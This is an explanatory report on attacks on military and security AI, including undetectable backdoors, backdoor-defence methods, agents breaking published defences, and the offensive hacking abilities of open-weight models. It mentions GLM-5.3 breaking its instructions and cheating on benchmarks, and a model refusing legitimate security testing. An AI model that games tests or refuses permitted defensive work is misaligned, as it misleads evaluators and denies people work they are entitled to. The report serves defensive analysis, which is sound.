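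A defender can record where every dataset and model file came from and check that each file matches the one its publisher released. This catches a file that somebody replaced after release, but not one that was bad from the start. The defender can also search for signals that make the model give the same wrong answer on many images. Such searches work best for small, simple signals like the cross. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will find.

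A defender can try to disable a backdoor without looking for it first. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) does this by replacing some of a model's internal parts with others. The researchers tested the method on a language classifier against an attacker who knew one plan for choosing the parts and had trained the backdoor into those the plan would leave in place. The defence still weakened the backdoor when the defender searched for another plan from a different random start and used that instead. The choice of parts works like a secret key, as the choice of detector does in the game. But the method is unlikely to help if all the replacement parts come from the same poisoned model.

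These checks are weakest for the most popular shared models, which many teams adopt without retraining from scratch. Navy A usually cannot rebuild such a model, but it can rebuild its own ship detector and compare the old and new versions on a set of images it has kept from its own aircraft.

### Public tools for attack and defence

Much of the software for these tests is free. IBM released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018, with ready-made attacks and defences that anyone can apply to a model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported further work on the toolbox through its GARD programme. GARD also produced a public test platform, a collection of photographs of printed attack patterns, and teaching material from Google. A later DARPA programme, SABER, is building teams to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions, using electronic warfare and ordinary hacking as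 well as altered images.

The US standards agency NIST published an updated taxonomy of attacks and defences in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life when they happen, much as the table for Navy B does. With shared terms, a buyer can more easily tell when a supplier who promises "robustness" has tested against altered images but not against poisoned data.

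Navy B can download the toolbox too. But like other published code, it mostly helps less skilled attackers, whose victims are likely to be organisations that never test their models.

Defenders who do test their models against public attacks get a reliable measurement they would otherwise lack. Talluri recounts that the researchers who created the standard attacks used by RobustBench tried them on more than fifty defended models. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the models' inventors had reported, often by more than ten points. Without public attacks, defenders would have kept trusting the higher figures. On balance, the tools therefore seem to help defenders who can retrain their models and hurt those who can't.

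AI agents may change how much skill an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues gave language models the paper and code for each of 75 defences and asked them to write a working attack. Their agent broke 75 per cent of the 24 defences that Google had rewritten as exercises, but only 13 per cent of the 51 in their original research code. The best agent on the research code broke 21 per cent. The research code was harder to attack largely because it was messy. The team could run the software from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code that it started with.

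Those results date from March 2025. AI models have since become far better at long programming tasks, so the rates are probably much higher now. If so, being awkward to attack no longer protects a defence, but its owner can test it with the same agent before using it.

### Attacks and ordinary failures

Another objection is that defenders worry too much about attacks. Hoogs, who built the fish detector for US fisheries scientists, thought that unvetted data and poor validation were bigger problems. Casola and Ali report that Ruzena Bajcsy of the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point at the same workshop. She said that nobody can guarantee a system's performance without knowing the limits of its sensors. For example, a detector trained on clear days may miss ships in haze even when nobody is trying to fool it.

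Nobody has good figures on which kind of failure is more common in use. Talluri found no field studies of attacks on deployed systems among the nine main sources he reviewed, and says that no academic laboratory monitors such systems for long enough at scale. Ordinary failures are almost certainly more frequent. Suppose 1,000 ships pass A's satellites in a year and the detector misses 10 per cent of them because of haze and low sun. If B disguises five more and the detector misses four of those, disguises cause four misses, compared with 100 from haze and low sun.

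But haze hides ships regardless of what they carry, while B chooses which ships to disguise and when. Missing four destroyers on the first day of a war could matter more than missing 100 trawlers.

Some measures help with both problems. A second sensor, such as radar, can find a ship that the camera missed because of haze or a painted tarpaulin, and a larger, more varied collection of images makes it easier to simulate realistic disguises. Adversarial training does not help with both, because it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. If A has one month and its detector still fails in haze, it should probably collect hazy images first, because B could otherwise wait for haze and sail without a disguise.

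## What armed forces and intelligence agencies have done with shared AI tools

Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly drones that carry the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer that robotics companies and hobbyists use to recognise images. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) describes one inside the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's defence intelligence service says can find and choose its own targets. Ukrainian forces fly the Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German company Quantum Systems that also has a Jetson, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS. She based it on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. The war is the closest thing so far to a field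 test of steps 2 and 3 of the argument, that rivals can turn shared tools into comparable abilities and that this cancels an advantage.

Most of the software that steers Ukraine's AI-guided drones began as free open-source vision models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). At least one company also uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot. It is less clear what Russian developers started from, but they can download the same models.

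The software takes over only at the end of the flight. A pilot flies the drone by radio until a target appears on the screen, then flips a switch. One algorithm tracks the target in the camera image while another flies the drone into the target. This helps because both armies jam each other's radio signals. Portable Russian jammers typically block signals within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in 12 seconds, so the software only has to guide it for that long to get it past such a jammer. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a camera and computer that do this for $50 to $100.

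### Who adapted, and how quickly

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) supplies most of the dates in the table.

| When | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2023 | First uses Lancet-3 drones that lock onto a target's image | |
| February and March 2024 | | Announces an equivalent, then demonstrates drones that do the same |
| Mid-2024 | Starts using drones guided through a fibre-optic cable | |
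| Autumn 2024 | | AI-guided drones begin to reach the front |
| May 2025 | Starts mass production of the Tyuvik, first shown in June 2024; flies small groups of drones that reportedly choose their own targets | Tests a "mother drone" that carries two attack drones; still trying to match Russian fibre-optic production |

Ukraine demonstrated its answer to the Lancet within three to nine months, but neither side's version worked well at first. In January 2024 a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris. That summer the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. He also said that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line instead of beside each target, which cut off drones soon after launch. Software that guides a drone over the last 300 metres cannot help one that never gets that far, so the Russians could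 limit the software's effect without having to match it.

Both armies then put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot and cannot be jammed. Weapons have been guided by wire for decades. Russia had large numbers of these drones from mid-2024, and Ukraine was still catching up a year later. The longest lag in this race was therefore in making enough of a technology that needs no AI. The Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used AI-guided drones at scale by early June 2025.

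Russian developers have gone further since then. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukraine considers them the first civilians killed by such a system. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson in the wreckage, which is better evidence of AI than exists for some other Russian drones. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that nobody outside Ukraine's intelligence service has confirmed that the V2U, another Russian drone, is AI-enabled.

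Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the Molniya's recognition software was also unencrypted, so investigators could read it. CSIS found that either army can copy captured hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on board, and one of their guidance systems also needs a PIN before each flight. Encryption probably does little more than delay the enemy, because a drone has to decrypt its model to use it, which means the key is somewhere in the wreck.

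The model is worth protecting even though it began as public software, because an attacker who has its weights can fool it far more reliably than one who has only a substitute model. If the Molniya's weights were as readable as its code, Ukrainian engineers can now test decoys and camouflage on the actual model before deploying them.

### What differed when the software was the same

In its military AI, Ukraine borrows algorithms freely but guards its data, the same distinction that Deborah Frincke made at the NSA. Its developers download a public model and retrain it on secret combat footage, often from one sector of the front and for one type of drone. Reconnaissance drones film tanks from high above while attack drones film them from near ground level, so footage from one type may be useless for training a model for the other.

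The footage also goes out of date. In 2022 a group of volunteers, which later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained models on video from roadside cameras to follow Russian columns. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the models lost most of their use because few columns were left on those roads. The team had to start again with video from drones. A rival who had stolen the first models would have gained very little from them by the following year.

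A model can't learn to recognise what is in raw video until somebody labels it. Avengers wrote common labelling rules, covering details such as resolution and season, so that volunteers and companies could contribute to a single dataset. It also keeps a separate set of test images, which show the same tanks in other colours, under camouflage, behind bushes or beneath anti-drone nets. According to Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, Frincke said the NSA got labels by letting analysts mark each result from a system with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so that people who know the subject keep correcting the model as they work.

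The speed of labelling can matter more than the design of the neural network. Zvook, a Ukrainian system of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new type. Its engineers then update every station remotely. An enemy who introduces a quieter engine therefore gains about a week before Zvook can recognise it, if the engine is still audible.

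Ukraine's Delta system gathers reports and video from all branches of its forces. Russia had no equivalent in mid-2025, and the Institute for the Study of War thought this gave Ukraine an advantage in training AI. But Ukraine was short of money, computing power and engineers with AI experience. Developers also need hardware to run a public algorithm, and China had banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine, while the minicomputer in Russia's V2U drone came from a Chinese company.

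Jamming can make a drone unreliable even when its software is good. The American company Skydio had been improving its image recognition since 2014, when it tracked athletes for sports videos, and the software was already good when the company sent its X2 drone to Ukraine. But the X2 was built to US military requirements from the early 2010s and could not change radio frequency, so Russian jamming made it unreliable. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and designed a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

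Training has the opposite effect, because the software replaces some of it. Flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use one with automatic guidance in 30 minutes to a day. An army that is losing experienced pilots therefore gains more from the same guidance module than one that has plenty.

How much these tools matter depends on procurement. Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and only 10,000 of them definitely had AI guidance, though Bondar cautions that the true number may be much higher. The United States has far more money, but its Replicator programme, which was meant to deliver several thousand drones between 2023 and 2025, delivered only hundreds, according to *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026).

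### Lending data without giving it away

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies and companies the use of the country's combat data, including millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of flights. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes the proposal as combining allies' algorithms with Ukraine's experience. Partners train their models on a Ukrainian platform and cannot take the videos away. The platform keeps adding new material, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

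The offer is good evidence that armed forces think combat footage is scarce. Ukraine's allies include the countries with the best AI companies, and they still want the footage. American warships alone produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, but a US Navy technology chief said the Navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it. Steckler and Winter-Levy add that American and Israeli combat footage mostly shows overhead views of operations against much weaker opponents.

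Keeping the videos in Kyiv protects less than it seems to, because a partner leaves with a trained model whose weights contain much of the useful information in the footage. But the model becomes outdated as tactics change, so the partner keeps coming back to train on new footage. This gives Ukraine leverage over its partners as long as the war produces new footage. That leverage would weaken after a ceasefire, and it may weaken sooner if artificial images become good enough to replace real ones.

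Brian Sadler of the US Army warned that an enemy who knows a system's training data can deceive it, and the arrangement also creates this risk. If ten allies train on the same images, their models may share blind spots, and a spy in any of the ten could look for those blind spots.

### A warship detector from 608 pictures

In August 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* on a public website. The name means "Zeus's shield" and is the Chinese term for Aegis, the American navy's air-defence system. The dataset held 608 pictures, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers. The pictures came from news sites, military publicity and Google Earth. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) used the dataset to estimate what a rival could do with public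 material.

They used ten graphics processors of a type first sold in 2016 to train YOLOv8, an object detector that anyone can download, on 557 of the pictures. On the other 51, it scored 0.926 out of 1 on a standard measure that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. They then built a three-dimensional computer model of a destroyer at sea, rendered it from many angles, and tested the detector on those images.

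| Test images | Score | Share of parts found | Share of detections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 pictures from the same dataset | 0.93 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rendered destroyer, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Rendered destroyer, from a slant | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Rendered destroyer, from nearly overhead | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

Navy B is in roughly this position, with a good public design and a few hundred unsuitable pictures. Gupta and colleagues doubted that any military would field such a detector. Part of the drop may be because the rendered images look artificial, so a real destroyer might be easier or harder to find.

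Even the overhead result has some use to an attacker. The dataset marks up to four parts on each destroyer. If the detector had an independent 18 per cent chance of finding each of four parts, it would find at least one on 55 per cent of passes (1 − 0.82⁴), and one is enough to show that a destroyer is there. The real figure would be lower, because haze or an awkward angle would hide all four parts together. Gupta and colleagues expected a small number of real images to make the weak model powerful, but they had none and did not test this.

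The Berkeley team also could not say who made the dataset. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, and the maker could have been a navy scientist, an academic or an undergraduate hoping for a job in the defence industry. The team's broader claim, that no state is likely to have better detection models than the public ones, is an assumption, since a state that had one would not publish it. The exercise does show one way shared tools help defenders. The team could assume that a rival would use a design like YOLO, so 608 stray pictures were enough to estimate the rival's ability.

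### Papers, tenders and contracts in China

The Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have shown interest in open-weight language models since at least 2024. That year, researchers at institutions linked to the PLA published a paper on ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military intelligence that they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the researchers had adapted the model with only 100,000 military dialogue records and had not said whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta has little power to enforce it against a foreign army that already has the model.

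After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, attention moved to Chinese models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents, from a period of about six months, for tools based on DeepSeek. The site Cheung and Lau searched posts around 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share of what the PLA buys. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, and could not verify all of those that Cheung and Lau had seen.

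McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites one request for translation and flight-path analysis, another for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third for "psychological attack" and propaganda. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American law bars from export to China, to run Qwen-32B and a model it called DeepSeek-70B. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant that model, it wanted the chips partly to run a modified American model.

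A tender shows that a unit wants something, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it works. The table sorts the evidence by how close it comes to use in the field and includes a Russian case for comparison.

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ChatBIT, built on Llama | Researchers made a prototype |
| Tender | Control of unmanned vehicles with DeepSeek | A unit wants such a system |
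| Contract award | Private companies hired to build DeepSeek tools | The PLA has chosen suppliers |
| Account by a user | An aircraft designer who says his team uses DeepSeek | Some staff use it for office work or research |
| Wreckage | The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | A force used the system in combat |

Public evidence about Chinese military use of open language models ends at the fourth row. Cheung and Lau report some pilot projects but call adoption "nascent". Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and treated them as a guide to priorities and ambitions. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA actually awarded in those two years, to 1,560 organisations. Those contracts show that the PLA spends money on AI across a broad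 industry, but they all predate R1, so they provide little evidence about DeepSeek.

Papers by PLA researchers need particularly careful reading. Cheung and Lau cite a claim in one paper that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but storing all of them at one byte each takes 671 gigabytes. The largest Jetson Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory. A much smaller distilled model would fit, but it would lack much of R1's ability. Other PLA experts were more realistic and wrote that R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles. They also reported that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, including over-aggressive choices of target.

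### The head-start sum

Owning a better model gives an army no advantage until its people use it. The head start is what remains of the lag by then. If a rival has an ability *L* months after it first appears, and the leader takes *F* months to field it, then

head start = L − F

If a rival gains the same ability six months after a new model appears, an army that fields the model in one month has a five-month advantage. An army that takes eighteen months has none, because the rival will already have had the ability for a year.

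This version assumes that the rival fields the ability as soon as it has it. Real rivals also need time, so the fuller sum is

head start = L + (rival's fielding time) − (leader's fielding time)

| Leader fields in | Rival fields in | Head start with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 months | 5 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | 17 months |
| 18 months | 0 months | None; the rival is 12 months ahead |
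| 18 months | 3 months | None; the rival is 9 months ahead |
| 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |

The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that an American lead of a few months is effectively meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But the last row shows that the lead lasts if both sides are equally slow, and disappears only if the rival absorbs AI faster. There is little evidence on whether China does. A PLA unit asked for a computer-security training system that worked with DeepSeek in March 2025, about two months after R1 came out. That is quick, but a request is only the first step in absorbing AI.

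Microsoft took eighteen months to make GPT-4 available on the American government's Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In a memorandum of 9 January, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to meet this target is to be a main criterion for future purchases. Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, and a board that meets monthly can waive any rule that is not required by law.

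By this calculation, cutting the fielding delay from eighteen months to one gains seventeen months, far more than keeping algorithms secret plausibly could. RAND's strictest security measures might add a few months to the lag, at great cost. This is probably the best argument against spending the next month on secrecy, and Dotterrer's advice to field new models faster rests on the same reasoning.

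However, the memorandum counts time from public release, when foreign users can often reach the same model through a website, and only until the model becomes available, which may be long before it changes how anyone fights. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between prototype and trusted operational use because they lack things like clean data and clear authority. OpenAI's models reach the Pentagon only through the cloud, so they cannot run inside a weapon or at a post that has lost its connection. A staff officer in Washington might have a new model in 30 days while a ship under radio silence keeps using the old one.

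### Errors that come with haste

The memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials should remove. There is a serious case for moving fast, because a force that waits takes losses that a better tool might have prevented, and Ukraine improved its drones by using them. The memorandum also calls for systems built from replaceable parts, so that a unit can remove a bad model quickly.

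But many military errors don't give the clear, same-day feedback that a drone's makers get when it misses a tank. Replacing models frequently also makes them harder to test. If a thorough evaluation takes three months and a new model arrives every month, the evaluators are always about three versions behind. The same model will also make the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, whereas human analysts make different ones.

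The worst known example of what can go wrong when armed forces strike quickly comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, now an AI-enabled targeting system run by Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

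A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams shared the work of checking them, each team would have about 29 minutes per target. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war began, but a check made months earlier would miss anything that has changed since. Even if 99.5 per cent of the thousand targets were correct, five strikes would hit the wrong place.

If the reports about old intelligence are right, a better algorithm might not have prevented the mistake at Minab, but a recent photograph and someone with time to look at it could have. Armed forces made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the maps and databases used for targeting had it in the wrong place. But faster software can make such errors more frequent, because it leaves people less time to notice them.

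### For and against relying on open models

An armed force that wants a language model can rent a closed one or download an open-weight one. If it downloads the model, it can run it on an isolated network, where the developer never sees its questions, and test it for as long as it likes. It can also retrain the model on secret data, as Ukrainian companies do with vision models, and the developer can't switch the model off. The Pentagon learned the value of that last advantage in its dispute with Anthropic, the first company to put a frontier model on classified American networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

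The case against rests largely on where the models come from. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than any other family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese models. They compared this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argued that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports them as saying that removing the models would take years.

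Their investigation looked at civilian companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Congress has already banned the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, so the risk to armed forces comes mostly through contractors and purchased software that may contain a Chinese model under another name.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. China cannot recall a model that someone has already downloaded, and model weights on an isolated computer cannot send data back to China. But China can withhold the next version, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A force that had built its tools around Qwen could then keep using the version it had, but that version would fall behind the best models.

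Hidden flaws are a better reason for caution. The chairmen warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Research on backdoors supports this in principle, because a trainer can plant one that no practical test of the model's answers will find. This is also true of American models. An open model is easier to inspect than a closed one, but inspection cannot rule out a backdoor. PLA analysts fear that an enemy who can download DeepSeek can study it for weaknesses, which is step 4 of the argument from China's point of view.

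If the Pentagon wants open-weight models but rules out Chinese ones, it has to accept a model about three months further behind the frontier. The extra lag probably matters very little for tasks like recognising vehicles, where Ukraine gets good results from small models and its own footage. It matters more for work that depends on general reasoning. The chairmen's first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would also serve contractors and allies.

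### Why combat results cannot isolate the algorithm

In the most quoted measure of what AI guidance achieves, CSIS found that automatic navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit falls from about seven to about 1.3.

These figures come from interviews, many of them with people who make or buy the drones, and the improvement depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots told CSIS that they hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without AI. The software would roughly double their hit rate, and might multiply a beginner's by five. A drone counts as hitting if it comes down within a reasonable distance of the target, which may damage a tank without destroying it.

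A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years was less impressed. In May 2025 he told reporters that the technology was still "raw" and that cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat. Both may be right about different drones on different days. Units probably also save their few AI-guided drones for targets that suit them, which would raise the hit rate regardless of how good the software was.

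There were too few AI-guided drones to have a visible effect on the course of the war. If 10,000 drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the other 1.99 million hit 15 per cent of the time, the AI-guided ones account for about 2.5 per cent of all hits. Any effect on the front line would be too small to distinguish from the effects of changes in jamming, ammunition, weather and the number of soldiers. Even insiders may not know what the software contributed to a whole campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, his company's model had played in the Minab strike, though Maven reportedly used the model.

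The guidance module is a cheap addition to an ordinary drone, so a drone unit could test it fairly by switching it on or off at random and counting the hits. About twenty flights would probably be enough to tell a hit rate of 15 per cent from one of 75 per cent. That would measure the whole module, including its camera, chip and training data. To compare a secret algorithm with a public one, the unit would have to keep all of those the same, and the difference in hit rates would probably be much smaller. Telling 70 per cent from 75 per cent reliably takes about 1,250 flights with each version, and the jamming would probably change before the unit finished.

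## What happened when both sides of computer security got similar models

In computer security, researchers can give a model a known flaw and count how often it succeeds, without jamming or weather affecting the result. In 2026 they could also watch a new hacking ability spread. Selected defenders got a powerful model in April, and by about the end of August anyone could download one of roughly similar ability.

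| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 is good at finding flaws in the Firefox browser but poor at exploiting them |
| April | Anthropic gives selected defenders a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview; Mozilla fixes 423 security flaws in Firefox |
| June | The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, releases the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| July | OpenAI's own test agents break into Hugging Face, which uses GLM-5.2 in its defence |
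| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights for about two weeks |
| September and October | Researchers use GLM-5.3 to break into six successive Firefox releases |

This was a natural experiment with no comparison group that lacked the models, and defenders, attackers and public attention all changed at once.

### One ability with two uses

A model looks for a flaw much as a human researcher does. It reads code, predicts where it might go wrong, then writes a test and runs it. If the program crashes, the model may have found a flaw, and it can refine the test until the crash is repeatable. Defenders and attackers both need to do this work. The defender then fixes the code and sends the fix to users, while the attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit that does something useful, such as reading private files.

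In early 2026 models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. The team then spent about $4,000 having the model try several hundred times to exploit the flaws it had found, and it succeeded in only two cases. Even those exploits worked only on a test version without Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines the code a web page runs. The team concluded that defenders had the advantage, but thought this was unlikely to last very long. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

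Attack and defense share so many steps that developers find it hard to train a model to help only one side. CAISI, which evaluates AI models for the US government, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without a stated malicious purpose. Claude Opus 4.7, however, refused so consistently that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A defender checking whether a flaw in its own product is dangerous might get the same refusals.

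### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

One part of the test consists of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years and eight require more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which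 had come out four months earlier.

The other part uses simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one imitates a company with about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

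| Who measured | Open-weight model | Level it reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

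CAISI and AISI used different tests but matched GLM-5.2 with the same model, so the four-month figure is fairly solid. But a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved quickly. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit of each. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

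In July, the British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and completed no exploits for the 41 flaws, while the best closed models completed 20 on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

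Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker does not need a reliable model if there are many possible victims. If the true success rate is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten such networks once each has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its builders put in for the attacker to follow.

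A month later GLM-5.3 came close to the April level. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score, although Claude Mythos 5, by then the stronger Anthropic model, scored 78 per cent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai kept the design of GLM-5.2 and trained it further on a larger set of practice tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. An open-weight developer that already has a good general model can therefore close part of a gap in hacking ability within weeks by training for it.

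A comparison by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By this measure, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, caught up in four to five months. In October, Epoch AI found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on an index that combines several hacking tests.

Benchmark scores may somewhat overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. The security company Irregular found that the model could carry out attacks with several stages but also that it broke its instructions, and Pogorelec (2026) refers to cheating in the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. If the model looked up answers during a test, its score does not show that it could find them in a real, unfamiliar network.

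Price also matters because it limits how many attempts each side can afford. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that is five months behind but costs a fortieth as much can search far more code for the same money.

### What defenders did with early access

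Anthropic expected other developers to reach Mythos Preview's level soon, so it gave the model first to a limited group of defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Each discovery protects people only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

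Firefox offers the best public record of the later steps. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total.

| How people found the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
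|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models, used by Mozilla | About 37 |
| Older methods, used by Mozilla | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

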